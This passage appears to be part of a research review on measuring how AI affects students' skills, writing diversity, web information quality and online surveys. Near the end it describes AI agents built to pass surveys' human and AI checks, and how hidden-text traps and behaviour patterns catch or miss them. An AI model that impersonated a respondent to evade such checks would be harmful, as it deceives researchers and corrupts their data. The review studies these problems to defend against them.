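Yⱼq is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic j in quarter q. The term δⱼ allows some topics to take longer than others, and τq covers anything that affected all topics in that quarter. Sⱼ is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. Tq is 0 until ChatGPT's release and then rises by 1 each quarter, so β is the extra change per quarter on word problems.

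For college students, β was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time each quarter. Over eleven quarters this compounds to e^(11 × −0.0284), or about 0.73, which the paper gives as a fall of 26.9%. The effect depended strongly on age:

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
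| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Older students do more of their work unsupervised and can use chatbots more freely, so this is what we would expect if AI were responsible. The time students spent on graph problems stayed about the same at every age.

Before ChatGPT, the trends for word and graph problems weren't parallel among the high-school and college students. Both groups were gradually getting slower on word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter in college. Allowing for this drift increases the college decline to 35.8%, because the drift ran in the opposite direction to the later change. However, the adjustment assumes the drift would have continued in a straight line, and the earlier data seem to rise and fall in cycles. Rismanchian and colleagues treat the fall in study time as supporting evidence and rely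 more on what happened under supervision.

### What the supervision test rules out

Some students take the ALEKS college placement test in a supervised test centre and others take it alone at home. This allows a falsification test of the claim that students speed up because they use AI. If the claim is right, the speed-up should disappear under supervision.

Without supervision, time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. This decline disappeared with supervision, where the estimated change was close to zero, with an interval from −3.0% to +3.1%. These estimates come from about 7.7 million unsupervised answers and 4.5 million supervised ones.

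This is strong evidence against explanations that should apply wherever students take the test. If schools had started teaching word problems better, or students had become faster readers or less patient, supervised students should have sped up too. It is also evidence against a change in the questions or the software. This comparison can't distinguish AI use from other forms of cheating, such as getting help from a friend, but those existed before 2022 and there is no obvious reason for them to have grown steadily since. Supervised and unsupervised students may also differ in other ways, since each college decides whom to supervise.

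Unchanged times don't show whether students know less, so the researchers also looked at correct answers. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. A general decline in maths teaching would not easily explain both results, but both would be expected if students used AI when they could and had learned less as a result.

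If students used to get 80% of word problems right, a 25% fall in the odds of a right answer, from 4:1 to 3:1, would bring them down to 75%. FutureEd describes the same result as a drop from about 80% to 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%.

The result is also much less certain than the one for time. The 95% interval for the odds runs from 0.56 to 0.98 times their earlier level. Starting from 80% correct, that could mean a fall of anywhere from less than half a percentage point to 11 points. The sample had 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, or fewer than five answers per question per quarter on average.

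The researchers tested how easily chance could produce such a result by randomly relabelling which questions were word problems and repeating the analysis 1,000 times. About 5.6% of these shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the real one. When they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty, the figure was 2.7%. Whether the result passes the usual 5% threshold therefore depends on which of two reasonable methods is used. The trends before ChatGPT showed no significant problem, but there were so few answers from that period that a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

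The chain of evidence also has a gap, because the study-time data and the test data cover different groups of students and neither records who used AI. Colleges usually let students take a first test unsupervised, practise and then try again, and the analysis of correct answers uses the later attempt. Since ChatGPT's release, students who use AI to do well the first time may have less reason to retake the test, which could change the mix of students who do.

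Similar comparisons are possible with ordinary college records, but they need a measure of what students can do without AI. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses by how much of the work AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the most susceptible courses rose by 0.04 points relative to the least susceptible, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to +0.10. The number of students who failed or withdrew did not detectably change. But course grades usually combine homework with exams. In the Chinese county, homework scores rose by nearly as much as exam scores fell, so a grade based equally on both would have barely changed.

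### What each comparison needs

| | Comparing people | Comparing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information about AI use | When each person started | Which tasks AI makes easy |
| Comparison group | People who haven't started | Tasks that AI doesn't help with much |
| Key assumption | Users and non-users would have changed alike | Both kinds of task would have changed alike |
| Most likely to go wrong | Something leads people to use AI and also lowers their scores | Something other than AI changes only one kind of task |
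| Estimated effect | The effect of starting to use AI | The combined effect of everyone's AI use on the exposed tasks |

Comparing more and less exposed people is better for measuring how a loss grows with years of use, provided the dates they started using AI are accurate. Comparing tasks needs no survey and avoids the bias that arises because people choose whether to use AI, but it can't show how much worse any particular user became.

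### When the comparison groups disappear

Both methods get weaker as AI spreads. In the two-class example, everyone is using AI by year 3, so the data can't show how large the effect is that year without further assumptions. A researcher could still compare the early class with the late one, but that would only show whether two years of use are worse than one.

The Chinese county still has thousands of non-users, enough for precise estimates, but those who remain will probably become less typical. Researchers could compare heavy users with light users instead, but they would miss whatever the light users had lost. If heavy users lose 30% and light users 5%, as the Chinese estimates suggest, the comparison would show a loss of 25%.

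Tasks that AI can't help with are disappearing too. ChatGPT has accepted images since late 2023, so a student can photograph a graph problem instead of describing it. Time on graph problems hadn't fallen by late 2025, perhaps because students still had to redraw the answer. AI agents that control a browser can do that step for them. Rismanchian and colleagues expect the boundary between problems AI can and can't help with to keep moving.

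A harm can seem to shrink when it spreads to the comparison tasks. Suppose students' time on word problems stays 27% below its old level, and their time on graph problems, which serve as the comparison, then falls by 20%. Relative to graph problems, word problems would now take 0.73 ÷ 0.80, or 91%, of their former time. The estimated effect would drop from 27% to 9%, and researchers might conclude that students had gone back to doing their own work. They can catch this error by also reporting the time spent on each kind of problem separately.

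Even with a perfect comparison group, neither method captures effects that reach everyone. Suppose AI lowers users' scores by 20 points, and teachers slow their lessons so much that non-users lose five points. Difference-in-differences would estimate a loss of 15 points for users and none for non-users. The spillover tests in the Chinese study could have detected this if some classes had slowed down more than others, but if every school in the county had slowed down together, the monthly term γₜ would have absorbed the change.

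The same applies to the ALEKS study. If chatbots have made students less patient with maths in general, students may do worse on both kinds of problem, and the regression would attribute the shared decline to the quarter. An interrupted time series would include that decline, but also the effects of everything else that changed for students after 2022.

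## Measuring narrower writing and weaker information

Writing narrows when texts become more alike, so researchers have to compare many texts to detect it, whereas a school can test a single pupil for a decline in algebra. Researchers also have to judge the quality of information across many web pages, because one false page matters little if people mostly find accurate ones.

### How to measure sameness

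Researchers usually begin by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the lists, here called a and b, using cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

You get a · b by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results. If you draw each list as an arrow, |a| and |b| are the arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that the texts have nothing in common. A higher average score across all pairs means lower semantic diversity, which is how much the texts differ in meaning.

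Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and none has a simple meaning. But suppose there were only two, one for how much a story is about the sea and one for how much it is about family. Three people write stories, first alone and then with AI, and readers rate them out of ten:

| Story | Alone | Rating | With AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 7 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 7 |
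| C | (0, 1) | 4 | (0, 1) | 6 |

Every arrow has length 1, so the similarity is a · b. Without AI, A and B score 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, A and C score 0, and B and C score 0.8, for an average of 0.47. With AI, writer A adds a family plot, and the average rises to 0.79. Every story got better, but the stories became more alike, even though only writer A changed direction.

Scores from different studies are rarely comparable. Some researchers compare each text with the average of all the others, which would give the three original stories 0.58 instead of 0.47. The topic affects scores even more. Texts students wrote on assigned topics without AI in the Middlebury trial scored about 0.79, while random websites score about 0.05.

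Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so researchers need other measures for style. One is the share of distinct three-letter sequences that two texts have in common. "Then" contains "the" and "hen", and "them" contains "the" and "hem", so they share one of three sequences, a score of 0.33. Vocabulary spread is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as texts get longer, so comparisons work best between passages of equal length. Compression programs such as gzip shrink repetitive text more than varied text. Compressing each page separately measures how much that page repeats itself, but not how much it resembles other pages.

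These measures can give opposite results. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on how people use computers. After chatbots arrived, vocabulary diversity rose by 18.9% and sentence rhythm didn't change, but papers shared about a tenth more of their four-word phrases.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays on six aspects of their structure. AI made the essays better and more alike in some respects, but more varied in others, such as how many perspectives they considered. A more specific prompt reversed the effect on the depth of the arguments. A researcher who tries several measures can therefore find support for concluding either that AI makes writing more uniform or that it makes writing more varied.

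### Better stories that resemble each other

An experiment with very short stories is a major source of the idea that AI can improve each text while making the texts more alike as a group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story on a topic. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

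Stories by people who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included qualities such as suitability for publication. The least creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But each story was also closer to the average of the others in its group, by 0.9 points out of 100 with one idea and 0.7 points with five. Doshi and Hauser describe this as roughly a tenth of the range among stories that people wrote alone, which makes it sound larger than a change of less than one point in 100. It is hard to say whether a reader would notice the difference.

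Later experiments mostly found effects in the same direction. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled earlier trials and found that people with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity result came from only six experiments in four studies, and dropping one outlier reduced the difference to 0.66. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from AI models and from people in five datasets. The AI ideas were more alike in all five, but the difference ranged from 0.4 to 5.5 standard deviations, so an average would do little to predict the next case.

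Contractor and Reyes found no such effect. The similarity of students' essays rose by only 0.003 when they could use AI, and the essays they wrote alone a week later showed no detectable change. Contractor and Reyes suggest this is because open-ended essay questions leave room for many different answers, but Doshi and Hauser's writers had at least as much freedom and their stories still converged. It seems more likely that the students' essays stayed varied because most students asked the chatbot to explain things and then did their own writing.

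A newer experiment supports this explanation. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next. The researchers randomly assigned how students would use it:

| Who came up with the story | Average similarity to the other stories |
|---|---|
| The student, without AI | 0.647 |
| The student, before AI drafted it | 0.710 |
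| The student and AI together | 0.743 |
| AI, with the student only approving | 0.779 |

The comparison with unaided stories is the weakest, because every student wrote alone first and could have changed their approach on the second day for reasons other than AI. Comparisons between the three AI groups don't have this problem. When AI led, each story mixed more genres than the unaided stories did, but the combinations were more alike from story to story. These stories were also less interesting than the ones the same students wrote alone. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, and newer models could behave differently.

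### AI text on the web

Outside experiments, writing can narrow in two ways. AI text may displace human text, which changes the mix even if nobody's own writing changes. People may also pick up AI's habits and use them when they write or speak unaided. Removing the AI text from a collection of writing would restore its variety if displacement were the cause, but not if people had picked up AI's habits.

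The broadest attempt to measure the effects of displacement is the Internet Archive study by Dolezal and colleagues. They collected 33 monthly samples of English-language websites first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one page per site. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. For each month, the researchers compared the amount of AI text with six measures of what people fear AI is doing to the web. They also asked 853 American adults whether they believed each claim:

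| Claim about the web | Measure | Correlation with AI text | Americans who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 (p = 0.004) | 61% |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 (p = 0.0003) | 72% |
| False information is more common | Share of checked claims found false | −0.19 (p = 0.27) | 75% |
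| Pages link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 (p = 0.48) | 70% |
| Texts are longer but contain less | How far gzip could shrink each page | −0.02 (p = 0.89) | 61% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Shared three-letter sequences | 0.24 (p = 0.17) | 83% |

Only the results for ideas and cheerfulness were statistically significant. The claim about style was the most widely believed but had no clear support, while the claim about ideas was among the least believed. The published survey figures for false information add up to 110%, so the 75% may be wrong. People who disliked AI or rarely used it were more likely to believe the claims, which suggests that some answers reflected a general opinion of AI more than anything people had noticed online.

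AI pages had an average similarity of 0.0701, against 0.0526 for other pages, a difference of 33%. New pages as a whole have become more alike by much less than that, because most pairs still include at least one page that AI didn't write. If a share p of pages are AI pages, the overall average is:

p² × (similarity of AI pairs) + 2p(1 − p) × (similarity of mixed pairs) + (1 − p)² × (similarity of human pairs)

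When the share of AI pages, p, is 35%, only about 12% of pairs consist of two AI pages. If mixed pairs (one human page and one AI page) are as similar as human pairs, average similarity rises from 0.0526 to 0.0547, or about 4%. If the similarity of mixed pairs is halfway between that of human pairs and AI pairs, the average rises by about 12%. If it is below about 0.048, AI text makes the web more varied, because it adds pages unlike the existing ones.

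AI-written pages may also resemble each other because they serve the same purpose. If companies mainly use AI to write product guides, those pages would be alike whoever wrote them. Comparing AI-written and human-written pages on the same subject would help separate the effect of AI from that of the subject.

### How far to trust the Internet Archive results

The study has only about four months of data from before ChatGPT. AI text grew through most of the period, so anything else that rose over those years would correlate with it. For example, if businesses had been moving their advertising onto the web, pages could have become more cheerful and more similar even if none of them were written with AI.

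The p-values also ignore autocorrelation, which is likely in series that change gradually. Suppose the AI share keeps 95% of its distance from its average from one month to the next, and similarity keeps 50%. By a standard approximation, the 33 months then contain about as much information as 12 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.47 would have a p-value of about 0.12 instead of 0.004. It would help to test whether months with an unusually large rise in AI text also had an unusually large rise in similarity.

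A longer baseline would help more, and archived web snapshots can provide one. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, a period that includes nearly four years before ChatGPT. They measured only how common AI text was, but other researchers could measure similarity in the same snapshots.

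Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of all web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Pew flagged only 10% in July, but it sampled pages differently and didn't correct for AI text that its detector missed. Visokay and colleagues' estimate was 11.6% for the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% for the least connected ones. If people mostly read well-connected sites, a random sample of pages overstates how much AI text they see.

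The accuracy result is the easiest to over-interpret because the sample is small. Dolezal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out up to five factual claims per page, then paid 50 people to check the claims from five pages each. That covers at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month on average.

A rough calculation shows how little such a sample can detect. Suppose 5% of claims on human pages and 10% of claims on AI pages are false. As AI pages grow from none to 35% of all pages, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75%. With about 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by 3.5 percentage points. The expected correlation would be only about 0.14, while significance with 33 months of data requires about 0.34. The study would have had roughly one chance in eight of detecting the rise in errors.

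The result is therefore evidence against a very large rise in errors, but it doesn't show that AI text is as accurate as human text. It also applies only to specific claims that checkers could look up, and a page can mislead people without making any such claims.

The finding on style is even less conclusive. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.54, which includes the 0.47 that was significant for meaning. Shared three-letter sequences are also a crude measure of style, since they depend partly on the subject. Two pages could have the same tone and sentence structure but share few unusual words.

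### Speech as a test of convergence

Any study of ordinary writing after 2022 struggles to separate displacement from convergence, because the people whose writing it examines may have used AI. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) found 14 uses of "enhance" in student reports from before chatbots and 122 in later ones. Students may have come to prefer the word, or a chatbot may have written it for them.

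Unscripted speech is better evidence of convergence, because people can't easily paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) has since been extended to April 2026 and now covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a comparison from a mixture of words it doesn't favour, chosen so that the mixture's use had followed the same path before ChatGPT came out.

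Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the comparison (95% interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, they found no similar rise, so an existing trend is an unlikely explanation.

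In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues tested whether chatbots could cause such changes directly. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers didn't test how long the habit lasted after the session.

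By early 2026, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts had since fallen to 15% below the comparison, probably because people had come to associate it with AI and newer models used it less. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

These studies show that AI can change how people talk, but not that people now talk more alike. If a few more speakers start using "delve", speech may become slightly more varied. To find convergence, researchers would need to measure whether the similarity between speakers has risen.

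Two studies also give reason to doubt that AI influences people's language unusually strongly. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which also studied unscripted speech, found a moderate rise in words associated with AI but warned that some of those words may already have been spreading. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real ChatGPT conversations and found that people adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as they do to other people, while the chatbot adapted far more to them. Still, ordinary adaptation could have a large effect if hundreds of millions of people are adapting to the same few models.

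### Writing before and after 2022

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that writing complexity varied less between texts after ChatGPT's release in both scientific preprints and Reddit posts, but the evidence from local news was weaker. The study also tested whether AI use in earlier months helped predict the loss of variation. For Reddit, the test used a 20-month lag, which left only 21 degrees of freedom, so the model could easily have fitted noise.

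Hubarava and Ineichen found that the language of scientific abstracts departed from its old trend in 174 of 304 comparisons. Changes in vocabulary often faded, while some changes in sentence structure lasted. These results can't establish that writing has narrowed, because a departure from the trend can make texts more alike or less alike.

An apparent loss of variety may also help writers. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that abstracts written since the arrival of chatbots contain weaker traces of the author's native language. The traces weakened much further when the researchers had an AI model rewrite whole abstracts. This is an improvement for scientists whose papers reviewers used to mark down for awkward English. In a pilot test for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers found AI-edited passages easier to understand and more exciting, even though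 these tend to have a narrower vocabulary.

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) accept that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who write in a dialect, but they worry more about losing useful differences. For example, repetition and missing grammatical words can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and an AI editor would remove them. They also argue that groups solve problems better when their members think differently. However, more uniform prose is only indirect evidence of more uniform thinking. Counting the different solutions people propose would be a better way to test whether AI has narrowed the range.

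### Questions that people no longer ask in public

The quality of information also depends on whether people keep producing and checking it. Programmers posted about 109,000 questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022, about 26,000 in December 2024 and about 4,000 in December 2025.

AI probably explains much of this fall in activity on Stack Overflow, though not all of it. The site was already past its peak in 2022, many common questions had answers, and newcomers complained about strict moderators. In a 2024 study, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. They estimated that ChatGPT had reduced the site's activity by about 25% within six months. Another study from the same year found no similar decline in Reddit's communities for programmers,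 perhaps because people also go there for company.

Fewer questions don't necessarily mean that programmers know less. Someone who gets a correct answer from a chatbot in ten seconds is better off than someone who waits a day for a stranger to reply. But nobody else can read or correct the chatbot's answer, which may be a loss. This would matter most for new software, which AI models have little training data on. A more direct indicator would be the share of common problems with new software that have a correct public solution within a month of its release.

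Wikipedia's traffic shows how counting bots as people can hide a decline. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, investigated a surge of apparently human visits and found that many came from bots built to avoid detection. The corrected figures showed about 8% fewer human page views than in the same months of 2024. The foundation blamed AI and search engines that answer questions directly, as well as young people's preference for video.

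Many of those people may still be reading Wikipedia's information, since chatbots and search engines draw on it. But visitors are also the people who become editors. Liang Lyu and colleagues reported in 2025 that, at least among new and popular articles, views and edits had fallen more for those that resembled ChatGPT's answers. To judge whether Wikipedia is getting worse, researchers would also need to measure how long errors survive and how quickly editors update articles after an event.

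### Bad papers and wrong answers

Retractions are a slow indicator of unreliable science, and the problem was growing well before ChatGPT. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the number of suspected papers from paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) had been doubling every 18 months, while the total number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years. A rise since 2022 is evidence that AI made the problem worse only if it exceeds the earlier trend.

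Invented references could be a faster indicator. Software can check whether a cited paper exists, and researchers can run the same check on papers from 2019 to get a baseline. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI detectors, reported finding at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the more than 4,800 papers accepted by a leading AI conference. An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked it, though the paper's findings may still be correct.

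Increasingly, people get answers from AI without visiting a page at all, so the accuracy of web pages matters less than the accuracy of those answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested ten leading chatbots with false claims from the news:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |
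| Didn't answer | 31% | 0% |

The share of responses that repeated a falsehood nearly doubled, largely because chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the questions they answered, the share rose from 26% to 35%. Whether people became worse informed depends on what they used to do when a chatbot refused. Some may have found a reliable article, while others may have gone on believing the falsehood.

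These figures describe 2025 models, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to current accuracy. They also come from questions chosen to make chatbots give wrong answers. Under other conditions, chatbots can make people better informed. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which presented evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

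## Setting up monitoring that stays comparable

NewsGuard could compare the chatbots of 2025 with those of 2024 only because it had tested them in 2024. Likewise, anyone who wants to know in 2036 how AI has affected a skill will depend on what people start measuring now and whether they keep measuring it the same way.

### The same people or new ones

A panel tests the same people every year, while a repeated cross-section draws a fresh sample each time. Panels need fewer people, because researchers compare each person with their own earlier score and lasting differences between people cancel out. If σ is the standard deviation of scores, n the number of people tested each year and ρ the correlation between one person's scores in two years, the standard error of the change in the average is:

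fresh samples: σ × √(2 ÷ n)

panel: σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

A panel that measures the same 400 people each year estimates change more precisely than a fresh sample of 400 each year. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and people's scores have a correlation of 0.8 between years, the standard error of the average year-to-year change is 0.47 points for the panel and 1.06 points for fresh samples. Fresh samples would need 2,000 people a year to match the panel's precision.

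A panel recruited in 2026 can't show whether people who enter the profession in 2032 ever acquire the skill. A rotating panel can follow the same people over time and also include new entrants. Each member stays for, say, four years, and every year a quarter of the members leave and new people join.

People also drop out early, and those who rely most on AI may go first, since many of METR's programmers didn't want to work without it. Suppose a panel has 500 heavy users, whose average score falls from 100 to 90, and 500 light users, whose average stays at 100. The true average is then 95. If 300 heavy and 100 light users have left, the remaining 600 average 96.7, which understates the decline by a third. Counting each remaining heavy user 2.5 times and each light user 1.25 times brings the average back to 95, which is correct only if the heavy users who left had declined as much as those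 who stayed.

Practice at the test can also hide a loss. If returning members average 101 and newcomers with similar backgrounds average 98 in the same year, practice probably accounts for about three points. Unless analysts subtract those points, a real loss of two points would look like a gain of one.

### When the test has to change

A frozen instrument is a test, question or scoring method that stays unchanged so that results from different years are comparable. Every test eventually has to change, because its questions leak or become outdated. Before retiring an old test, researchers should run it alongside the new one for at least a year, as happened with the US long-term trend assessment in 2004.

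The overlap has to be large, because any error in it affects every later comparison with the old series. If 200 people take the old test and another 200 take the new one, with the same standard deviation as before, the standard error of the difference between the tests is 1.5 points. Testing more people in later years won't reduce it. If the same 200 people take both tests in random order, the standard error falls to about 0.7. A second overlap year helps check whether the difference is stable. If the new test is four points easier in the first year and seven points easier in the second, the two tests probably measure different things, and no simple conversion will join the series.

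Markers' standards can drift too. To check for this, a school can mix some undated essays from 2026 into each later year's pile and see whether they still get the same marks. If an AI model does the marking, the school needs its own copy so that the model stays the same.

The raw answers, recordings and exact instructions are also worth keeping along with the scores, because researchers in 2036 may want to measure something nobody has thought of yet.

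Researchers need to keep the test conditions as fixed as the questions. People should take the test each time in a supervised room, without AI, and with the same time limit and payment for correct answers. On the same day, researchers should record when each person started using AI, how many hours a week they use it, and whether they mostly ask it to explain things or to do the work. Researchers should take this information from usage logs when people agree to share them.

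### Keeping a comparison group

An organisation can keep a comparison group for longer by introducing a tool to its offices in random order. If it adds ten offices every six months, then until the last ones start, the offices still waiting show what would have happened without the tool.

When people are free to use AI anyway, researchers can randomize encouragement instead. They offer half the group, chosen at random, a free subscription or a reminder, and then calculate:

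effect of use = (average score if encouraged − average score if not) ÷ (share using AI if encouraged − share using AI if not)

If 70% of the encouraged group use AI and the group averages 96 points, while 50% of the other group use AI and that group averages 97, the estimated effect of AI use is −1 ÷ 0.2, or −5 points. This estimate applies only to people whose AI use depended on the encouragement, and it assumes that encouragement changes scores only through AI use. A training course that also taught the skill being tested would violate this assumption. Because encouragement changed the behaviour of only one person in five, the study needs about 25 times as many participants as a trial in which everyone did as assigned.

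Where nearly everyone already uses AI, it makes more sense to encourage people to use it less, for example by paying them to work without it one day a week. This is easier to justify than pushing students towards a habit that may harm them. Random delays are fairest when an organisation can't train everyone at once, but they are hard to defend for a tool known to save lives. In either design, participants should know what they are agreeing to, and the researchers should decide beforehand what result would make them stop the study.

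### Recording what the AI did

An hour with a chatbot in 2026 may be nothing like an hour with one in 2031, so researchers who measure exposure also need a record of how the AI behaved. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes asking language models the same questions every day or week and saving the answers. Companies change their models often, sometimes without announcing it, and answers may also depend on the surrounding software and on what the chatbot remembers about the user. If nobody asked a question last year, researchers usually can't find out how the model would have answered it then. Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, but a saved copy doesn't include the search tools and instructions that came with the product.

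*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a small existing version of this kind of monitoring. The system, AI Watchman, prompts models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages about 421 social and political topics, and counts how often they refuse. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing more passages about Israel. In September GPT-5 began refusing some about abortion medication, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on such drugs. GPT-5's change reversed within a week, according to Metaxa and Engler, who say no one can prove from such data why a model changed.

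Some of these changes could be noise. The system has 3,121 passages in 52 categories, about 60 each. At the overall refusal rates, a typical category would have only one or two refusals, so three or four more would look dramatic. Testing 52 categories every week at the 5% level would produce about 135 false alarms a year for each model. Repeating each question several times in the same week would show how much answers vary when nothing has changed.

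AI Watchman tracks refusals, but the same approach could help researchers study students' skills. They could send chatbots the same 200 homework problems each month and record how often they give a full solution and how often they give only a hint. If students' results improved in 2029, researchers could check this record to see whether chatbots had started giving fewer full solutions.

The Carnegie proposal would cover many more models, countries and languages than the existing system. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that this would be costly and complex. It would measure the answers AI gives people, but a separate study would have to find out how those answers affect them.

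### AI-written answers in surveys

Online surveys are a cheap way to follow people for ten years, but AI may now be filling in some of the surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that gave coherent answers and passed his checks for inattentive people and for AI.

AI agents that answer online tests could hide a decline in human skill. For example, people might average 60% on a test now and 55% five years later. If a fifth of the later responses come from AI agents that score 95%, the measured average is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 95, or 63%, so the skill appears to have improved.

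To estimate how often AI agents answer online surveys, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues put 12 tests for AI into one survey (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026). They gave it to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms. Five of the tests rarely flagged people but often flagged agents. These included checks for unnatural typing and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the platforms, the figure ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a panel that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

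Those figures are rough, since each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents and some people may have failed because they pasted text or looked up answers. But the flagged responses changed a result. Mechanical Turk panel respondents rated using AI in surveys as much more ethical than in-person respondents did (2.33 against 0.86). Without the flagged responses, the panel's average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

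Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat and mix up separate risks. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The low failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific partly supports their argument, but it doesn't help researchers who recruit respondents elsewhere.

It is important to keep the tests for AI secret. The agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey all failed, but a designer who knew every test built an agent that the tests never caught. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. This loss discourages people from using such agents, but it will do so less if agents get cheaper. A long-running survey should keep its questions the same, keep changing its tests for AI, and save the raw typing data so that researchers can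 apply new tests to earlier responses.

A respondent's behaviour on the survey page is a better sign of AI use than their answers alone. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors could spot answers written entirely by a chatbot but did little better than guessing when an agent played a consistent character. A new method that looks for patterns across a respondent's answers ranked AI respondents as more suspicious than human ones 75% of the time, up from 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

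People who get a little help are harder still to catch. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. They may not all have been using AI, but even one pasted answer matters on a test of skill. Rilla and colleagues suggest blocking copy and paste, asking for spoken answers or holding live video sessions. Live sessions offer the best verification but take much more staff time. A survey that can't supervise everyone could supervise a random tenth of participants each year. If the gap between supervised and unsupervised scores grows, the online trend is no longer safe to use.

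### Who is monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review by the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether a system works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale impacts. Even in the last category, which seems most relevant to slow harms, the review covers measurements of AI systems themselves and explicitly excludes indicators of how society is changing. It lists missing baselines and the burden of long-term tracking among the unsolved problems, but doesn't set up any monitoring itself.

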